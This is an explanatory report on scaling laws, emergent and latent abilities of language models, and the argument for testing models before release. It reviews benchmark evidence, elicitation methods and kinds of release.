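# Unpredictable Emergent Capabilities of Large Language Models and the Case for Testing Before Release

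## Language models, scaling laws and testing before release

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers) that predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a well-known early example, and its successors include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2022 and 2023, researchers reported that such models gain some abilities suddenly as developers make them larger, and users kept finding abilities in released models that the developers had not known about. Many people concluded that because nobody can forecast what a new model will be able to do, its developer should test it before letting anyone else use it. The strength of this argument depends on what developers can forecast and on what they mean by "test" and "release".

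### Training, loss and compute

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next token in a large body of text. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a token as a word or part of a word. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start as random values. At each step, the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Programmers specify how the network learns, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains, and discover afterwards what it can do. They do not write in rules of grammar or facts about the world.

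A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the loss measures how far off the prediction was. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. Researchers report the average over a long stretch of text. The loss would be 0.69 if a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it always gave it one tenth. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have had a loss of about 10.8.

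Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six FLOP per parameter per token. The prediction takes two, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

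### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that when developers spend their compute well, loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the choice of tokens and has no deeper meaning. The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues saw it hold across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Multiplying the compute by a fixed factor reduces the loss by a fixed proportion, whatever the starting point. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

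The line has to bend somewhere, because text is not perfectly predictable and even an ideal predictor would have some loss left. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the formula after training more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. On a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, a developer who enlarges the model must train it on fewer tokens, which lowers the second term and raises the third. Their sum is smallest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)), while the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is again a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the two growth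 exponents in three ways and each time got values close to one half, which means that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the disagreement by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often go well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run.

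So two capable groups fitted the same kind of law and reached quite different recipes, which is a reason for caution about calling loss simply "predictable". Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the trouble with small-scale laws to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer picks before training. They could see no law in their small models when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Even then, small errors compound when one extrapolates. In the tests that *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports, the Chinchilla formula also did worse the further it was extrapolated beyond the compute range of the fit. It seems safest to treat a scaling law as a good local fit rather than a law of nature. Developers still rely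 on scaling laws because they can typically afford to train their largest models only once and want some idea of the result beforehand.

### From loss to scores on tasks

Most people care less about a language model's loss than about whether it can do things like translate or write code. Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

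A model's score on a benchmark can change sharply while its loss barely changes, because loss is an average over a broad sample of text and a benchmark tests only a small part of what that sample covers. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition sum. If the probability that a model assigns to those answers rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the model goes from useless to reliable at sums, but its average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too little for a developer to notice on the loss curve. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where the seasonal average is much easier to predict than any given day. The scaling law predicts average loss, but not how well a model will do on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*,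 found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the 46 tasks they re-examined.

Loss still indicates a good deal about a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities when their loss is the same. This is useful for comparing two existing models, but much less useful for predicting what the first model to reach a lower loss will be able to do, because there is no earlier model with that loss to examine.

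A model's score also depends on how the tester prompts it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 the same trivia questions in three ways. It answered 64.3 per cent correctly with an instruction alone (zero-shot prompting), 68.0 per cent with one worked example in the input, and 71.2 per cent with several (few-shot prompting). The model's parameters were the same throughout, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on examples of the desired behaviour, typically thousands or more for a single task. Brown and colleagues also noticed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew. If that pattern is general, a tester who gives only an instruction will underrate large models by more than small ones.

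Elicitation means drawing out a model's ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation at the time of use. A latent ability is one that a trained model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. Elicitation has become more important since 2020. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements increasingly come from what developers do after initial training, including letting a model spend more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. The formulas above describe only the loss from initial training, not these later improvements.

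### Four moments for checking

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the system acts against its developer's intent. A standard example is finding ways to exploit software flaws. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, describe how a developer could look for these capabilities at every stage of a model's life cycle.

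Before training begins, only weaker models are available to evaluate, from earlier runs and from experiments leading up to the new one. The developer can use these evaluations to try to forecast the results of the planned run. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can delay the run, change the data or the method, or train a smaller model. During training, researchers can evaluate the unfinished model at regular intervals and pause the run if they find something worrying.

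Pre-deployment testing means examining a trained model's abilities and behaviour before people outside the developer can use it. Shevlane and colleagues want external researchers and auditors to test models alongside the developer's staff. They suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing, because the work takes time. If the results are bad, the developer might withhold the model, or release it with more safeguards or to fewer people.

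Monitoring after release is the last of the four. Users find applications and ways of prompting that no tester tried, and developers keep updating the model, so Shevlane and colleagues expect monitoring to lead to new evaluations.

Forecasting, testing before release and monitoring after release differ in what developers can learn from them and what harm they can still prevent. A forecast might allow developers to avoid creating a dangerous ability, but it is about a model that hasn't been built. Monitoring shows how people actually use a model, but by then it could already cause harm. Testing before release is appealing because developers can examine the model itself before the public has access to it.

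### Kinds of release

Release is not always a single event, because a model may reach different people by different routes. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The level of access matters for testing because it determines who can find an unexpected ability and whether the developer can do anything about it.

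Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. A test before public release may therefore come after the company has used the model for some time. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them do things that customers' chatbots cannot, such as change experimental code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use but leave key terms undefined, whereas a proposed federal act would tie enforcement only to external release.

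In a limited release, the developer admits selected users or widens access in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, while it studied possible harms. Governments can also get early access. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs US agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using this scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the US administration stopped asking American developers to withhold unreleased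 models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

Most people use language models through a chatbot or an API, which lets other software query the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can log what users do, limit how often they query the model and withdraw access. It can therefore still act if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

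Releasing a model's weights removes most of that control. Anyone with the right hardware can download them, run the model privately, fine-tune it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Solaiman points out that weights can also be released by accident. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. Monitoring can still turn up surprises in a downloadable model, but a developer who learns of one can do little beyond warning people, so testing before release is close to the last useful check.

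Before releasing a model, a developer knows its loss but knows about its abilities only to the extent that someone has looked for them. If nobody can predict what a model will do, does it follow that its developer must test it before release?

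## Emergent abilities: the definition and the 2022 evidence

Two papers from 2022 contributed much to the belief that nobody can predict what a new language model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues described how particular abilities can appear abruptly while average loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues then defined such abilities and listed many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Both papers mostly compiled results that other researchers had already published, so their evidence comes from models that several companies had trained for other purposes.

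### What counts as emergent

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance.

They adapted the idea from Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), which drew on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that knowing the laws governing particles is not enough to work out how a large collection of them will behave. Physicists, for example, had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity some 30 years before they explained it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*,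 take Anderson's "different" to mean that a large system needs a new description with new variables. An engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules, and this doesn't require any sudden change. On this view, a jump in a benchmark score is not in itself evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence that the network had formed new, more compact internal representations, and they think "learning" is a good enough word for most of what AI researchers call emergence.

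A developer deciding whether to test a model probably doesn't need the physicists' concept of emergence. But the looser usage in writing about AI is ambiguous, because "emergent" can mean that a change is qualitative, that nobody deliberately trained for it, that it is sharp, or that it was unpredictable.

Steinhardt used "emergence" to mean qualitative changes that result from quantitative increases, and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Emergence in this sense includes both uranium going critical at a definite mass and people gradually specialising in different trades as their community grows.

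Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, object that this is ambiguous. It might mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. They knew of no proven case of this, because researchers had no method for tracing an output back to everything in the data that might have contributed to it. Or it might mean only that the developers did not know what was in the data. Such cases are easy to find, but in that sense training a language model is just "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Although Rogers and Luccioni meant this as a criticism, the second meaning is enough to support the argument for testing, because a developer who doesn't know what is in the data can't know what the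 model has learned from it.

People most often confuse sharp changes with unpredictable ones. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. An ability can also improve gradually from one model to the next and still surprise the developer if nobody tested for it. The 2022 definition makes this confusion easy because Wei and colleagues go straight from observing that small models lack an ability and large ones have it to a conclusion about whether the ability can be predicted. That conclusion holds for a forecaster who only extends the curve of past scores on the same task, but someone with other information about the small models might still predict the ability.

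An ability can count as emergent under the definition even if researchers deliberately trained the model to have it. *Emergent Abilities* lists eight-digit addition by models fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps, an ability that appears at only 40 million parameters. Yet in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) says emergence is notable partly because the trainer never explicitly specifies these abilities. So even Wei, who helped write the definition, sometimes uses the term in more than one sense.

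### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of abrupt change as models grow. The first is adding two three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters do this correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, the model with 13 billion gets 8 per cent right, and the model with 175 billion gets 80 per cent. The second is the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters stay below 30 per cent, and the full model with 280 billion reaches 60 per cent. The third is writing short computer programs. In a family of Google models, the share of programs that solve the problem rises from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

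The programming example is the weakest. A model that solves 6 per cent of problems already has some of the ability, and doubling the model's size roughly doubled the score. A score proportional to model size would look much the same on the usual graph, staying close to zero for most of the way and then rising steeply, because each step along the axis multiplies the size by ten.

The results on addition and MMLU are more impressive, but the models are far apart in size. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the next Gopher model below 280 billion has 7.1 billion. Rogers and Luccioni think that models of intermediate size would probably reveal a smooth transition, but nobody can tell from these figures. OpenAI did face a jump when it went from 13 billion to 175 billion in one step, whatever the curve looks like in between. But it could have checked performance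 at an intermediate size by training a 50-billion-parameter model on the same data, for less than a third of the compute used on the largest model.

Ganguli and colleagues reconcile these jumps with smooth loss by noting that any one task is a tiny fraction of what a model can produce. This explains how the two patterns can coexist, but not when or why performance on a particular task will jump, which they write is unclear.

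Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict reoffending, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had published on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The data included whether each person reoffended and their score from COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend within two years. The researchers described these defendants to models of increasing size, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and asked for a prediction. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS.

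The larger models were also more biased. COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included it.

Ganguli and colleagues describe accuracy increasing with model size and the bias rising smoothly, yet they call this "abrupt emergence". The experiment still illustrates that a general-purpose model can pick up a questionable skill that nobody intended, and that its developer won't know about it until someone tests for it.

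### The list of few-shot abilities

Most of the examples in *Emergent Abilities* come from few-shot prompting. The table lists the smallest model in each family that did clearly better than chance. PaLM is a Google model from 2022.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
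| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Relating ideas such as compass directions to a grid made of text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

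The highest threshold is about 200 times the lowest in compute. The thresholds also depend on how one measures scale. Chinchilla scores above chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about the same compute.

Some entries, such as TruthfulQA, are weaker evidence of emergence than others. TruthfulQA selected its questions adversarially against GPT-3, so unsurprisingly, no GPT-3 model of any size beats chance on it. Wei and colleagues also looked at a version of TruthfulQA in another test suite and classified it among the tasks on which models beat chance but scale makes no consistent difference.

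The best evidence that abilities emerge sharply probably comes from LaMDA, a Google model for conversation. It came in 13 sizes, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters, and neighbouring models at the upper end differ only three- to fivefold in training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, LaMDA's score stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rises sharply at about 10^23 FLOP, or 68 billion parameters. GPT-3's score on the same problems starts to rise at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues saw similar curves for unscrambling words and for turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. With this many model sizes, a long gap between them can't explain the sharp rise.

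### How BIG-bench measures a breakthrough

Those arithmetic problems belong to BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, 450 authors from 132 institutions worked on BIG-bench. They wanted tasks they believed were beyond the models of the time.

The BIG-bench team also tried to put a number on suddenness, with formulas that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. Take the scores of a series of models from smallest to largest, and call the difference between each score and the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

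Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, every step is 20, and linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 instead, the one large step dominates the mean, and linearity falls to about 2.1. The median step is still 1, so breakthroughness rises to 80.

These measures separate the two patterns well, but they have limitations. If the small models had scored 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, breakthroughness would rise tenfold to 800, although the jump would not be ten times as sudden. The formulas use model size only to order the scores, so a jump between two models of nearly equal size counts the same as a jump across a fortyfold difference. A high value also means only that the scores jumped, not that the jump was impossible to forecast.

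Using these measures, the BIG-bench team found that tasks that draw mainly on knowledge or memory improve gradually and predictably, while breakthroughs tend to occur in tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle scoring rules. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 of the gradually improving tasks with six breakthrough tasks and found that the breakthroughs came once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level.

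Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks differently. Two of them went through 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye and agreed on a label for each. They judged 67 tasks, about a third, to be emergent. The ability first appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of these, and only with PaLM on the other 42. Performance improved smoothly on another 58 tasks and stayed at chance for every model on 45, while the remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

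Their lists don't support any simple rule about which abilities emerge. "Simple arithmetic" is among the smooth tasks, "modified arithmetic" among the emergent ones and "multistep arithmetic" among the flat ones, so a threshold for "arithmetic" depends heavily on which problems the tester sets. Analogies, word meanings and truthfulness had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, and mathematics had a fairly low one, although Wei and colleagues had expected reasoning and mathematics to produce the most. Tasks with several steps were often flat, which is hard to reconcile with the BIG-bench team's pattern. A forecaster who relied on the type of task would have had little success.

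Wei and colleagues also pointed out that steady improvement can look like a sudden jump if the scoring rule gives no credit for partly correct answers. This later became the main objection to their paper. On six emergent tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss was already improving while its score was still flat. They thought the scoring rule could be only part of the explanation, because multiple-choice tasks also show jumps and because they could not predict from the loss when a jump would come.

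### Cases that strain the definition

The Word in Context test shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. The tester gives a model two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word means the same thing in both, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right and learns only to predict what comes next. They suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions.

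Chinchilla failed as well. Google then scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger model scored clearly above chance without a two-way design. Both PaLM models had trained on the same amount of text, so this is a fairly clean comparison. OpenAI's researchers may still have been right that a two-way model would do better, but they were wrong if they thought that more scale would not be enough. A developer could make the same mistake with a dangerous capability by taking the failure of the largest existing model as a sign that the whole approach cannot produce it.

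PaLM is also evidence that scale is not the only cause. The version with 62 billion parameters does better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) do not. The tasks include answering reading comprehension questions from a graduate admissions test and guessing a film from a string of emoji. PaLM 62B took slightly less compute to train than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be better training data, with more code and more languages, or details such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested each difference separately, because it would cost too much.

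On these 14 tasks, the smaller model has the ability and the larger ones lack it, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. The definition can still hold if it is applied only within a family of models that share their data and design. But then an emergence threshold applies only to one developer's data and design, and another developer's models may gain the ability at a smaller scale. Thresholds also fall as methods improve. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

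One of the 45 flat tasks was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Wei and colleagues called the flat tasks "prime candidates for future emergence", and models have since gained the ability to solve these puzzles. The corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize, which maintains it, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 per cent in November 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the improvement to systems that reason at length before answering. It reports that models without this step still did poorly in March 2026, so larger models alone do not explain the improvement.

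The newest test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, is harder. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid, without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a person seeing the game for the first time, so a model that finishes a level in many more moves scores poorly. In March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78 per cent in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent two weeks later, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44 per cent in late September and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent in November.

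The improvement was fast, and there are signs of a qualitative change. Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which no model had done before in these tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But ARC Prize's table can't establish whether this is emergence under the 2022 definition, which compares smaller models with larger ones, because the table orders models by date and gives no information about size or training compute. Successive models also differ in their data and training methods, and the developers had known about the benchmark since March and had a strong incentive to improve their scores on it.

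The closest thing to a comparison by size is between two Anthropic models of the same generation. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 2.82 per cent, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 per cent. Their scores on ARC-AGI-1 were much closer, at 89.0 and 96.5 per cent. These results look a lot like the 2022 pattern, though two models are too few to establish a curve.

Scores also depend heavily on the test harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. ARC Prize's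 results table lists 99.95 per cent for the same release. The other harness in use preserves the model's reasoning from move to move, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the publicly downloadable games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without changing the model's weights. Much of the ability was evidently already latent in the model.

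The ARC-AGI-3 results are better described as fast progress over time, partly through elicitation, than as emergence in the 2022 sense. The distinction would have made little difference to a developer planning in March, because all the scores were near zero and there was no trend to extend.

### Risks with and without emergence

The 2022 lists consist mostly of sums, quizzes and word puzzles, and include no dangerous capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues call their three examples "relatively anodyne", but infer that harmful abilities may appear in the same way. This inference is reasonable because the training algorithm treats harmful and harmless text alike, but it rests on analogy rather than observation.

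Wei and colleagues also write that risks such as bias and toxicity deserve attention whether or not they are emergent, because some of them increase with scale anyway. For instance, larger models memorise more of their training data, including text that someone may want to keep private. Ganguli and colleagues found that the amount of rude or disrespectful language their models produced rose smoothly with model size. A developer could have predicted that increase but would still have had to decide how much of this language was acceptable.

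## Abilities discovered after a model is released

The 2022 evidence on emergence compares different models. Users also kept discovering new abilities in released models that had not changed, as they learned better ways to use them. Even a developer who could forecast every jump in ability with scale might therefore release a model without knowing what people could do with it.

### Latent abilities and capability overhang

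A trained model's capability overhang on a task is the difference between the best score people have got from it and the best score they could get. The score depends on their method, which includes the prompt, any tools and the amount of computation the model uses for each answer. The best possible score takes into account every method they have the resources to use, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Latent abilities fall within this gap, and elicitation narrows it. Anderljung and colleagues, who take the phrase "capability overhang" from Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, use it more loosely for the way users keep finding prompts that improve a model's performance.

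A model's best known score can rise but not fall as people try more methods. Nobody can measure the overhang, meaning how much higher the score could go, because it depends on methods that nobody has tried. The writer Gwern (2020) reminded other users of GPT-3 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". When GPT-3 seemed to fail at something, Gwern could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked.

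Researchers look for emergence by testing models of different sizes with the same method, and for latent abilities by testing the same model with different methods. Prompting fits the second description best because it leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, if only slightly, and a model given a calculator may still be bad at sums without it. It is debatable whether such abilities were ever "in" the model, but a developer deciding on a release doesn't need to settle this, since people can get the abilities from the released model either way.

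### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known example comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They mainly tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, and the model wrote out some reasoning. They then gave the question and the reasoning back to the model, with a phrase asking for the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

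| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight worked examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The extra sentence probably helps because a language model writes one token at a time and can use everything it has already written. With the sentence, the model writes out its steps and can use each result in the next, rather than having to produce the answer more or less at once.

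The wording of the instruction affected scores a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, where "Let's think" scored 57.5 per cent and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 per cent. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for wording better than people had found. It produced a longer version of "Let's think step by step", which raised the scores to 82.0 per cent on MultiArith and 43.0 per cent on GSM8K.

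Some of the reported gains from step-by-step prompting are smaller than they look. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the score rose from 12.8 to 91.4 per cent. Guessing should give about 50 per cent, so the first figure mostly reflects answers in the wrong format. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, the model scored 53.8 per cent without step-by-step reasoning. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline only from 17.7 to 22.7 per cent, so the gain in arithmetic is real. Step-by-step prompting didn't help on common-sense questions.

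The added sentence also did little for small models. Scores on the two arithmetic sets rose steeply among the largest models when the sentence was included, but hardly rose with size under the plain prompt. The curves that researchers used as evidence of emergence therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. A tester who had chosen the right task but used the plain prompt would have concluded that even the largest model was bad at it.

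The original GPT-3 also improved. Its weights dated from 2020, so the ability had been available for about two years. Two other researchers had proposed a similar sentence in 2021 but had not measured its effect across different tasks. Much of what people knew about prompting at the time was scattered over blogs and social media, where a developer could easily have missed it.

### Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

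Outsiders can also build a scaffold around a model, which is a program that splits a task into parts, stores notes and feeds the results of each action back to the model. In 2023, researchers connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given a one-line request to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code to run it. GPT-4 can't run chemistry experiments by itself, so no test of the model alone would have measured this ability directly.

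Many people can also fine-tune models. AI companies often let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and people can fine-tune models they have downloaded. According to Anderljung and colleagues, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 in March 2023 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT.

Improvements of this kind are hard to compare, because ten percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia quiz don't mean the same thing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model with some enhancement scores p*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then

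Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

These estimates relied on other researchers' published results rather than new experiments, and those results usually gave only a lower bound on how much training compute an enhancement was equivalent to. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM improved more on GSM8K from worked examples with reasoning than from scaling up to 540 billion parameters. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, so the worked examples were equivalent to at least a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

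| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of usual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Several benchmarks | over 9 | none | 10 |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Scaffold that tries and revises solutions | Programming | over 10 | none | 80 |
| Trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics problems | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
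| Better ways of choosing among candidate programs | Programming contests | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Science | about 5 | 10% | 1 |
| The same | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Giving one model access to a translation system made no noticeable difference to its translations, while fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times, judged by which answers people preferred. That figure overstates the benefit of the fine-tuning, which aimed at precisely those preferences and brought no gain on many ordinary benchmarks.

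A very high ratio can also mean that training compute doesn't help with the task. Davidson and colleagues estimated a ratio of over 220 for one combination of web browsing and answer selection on TruthfulQA, but no size of GPT-3 beat chance on that benchmark. If scale doesn't raise a score, almost any improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues warn about this problem in general, and about researchers' tendency to publish comparisons that favour their own methods. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

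The typical figures seem more trustworthy than the extreme ones and are still large. In the 2022 list of few-shot abilities, the highest compute threshold was about 200 times the lowest. A 20-fold gain would cover more than half of that range on a logarithmic scale, though only for tasks the enhancement helps with.

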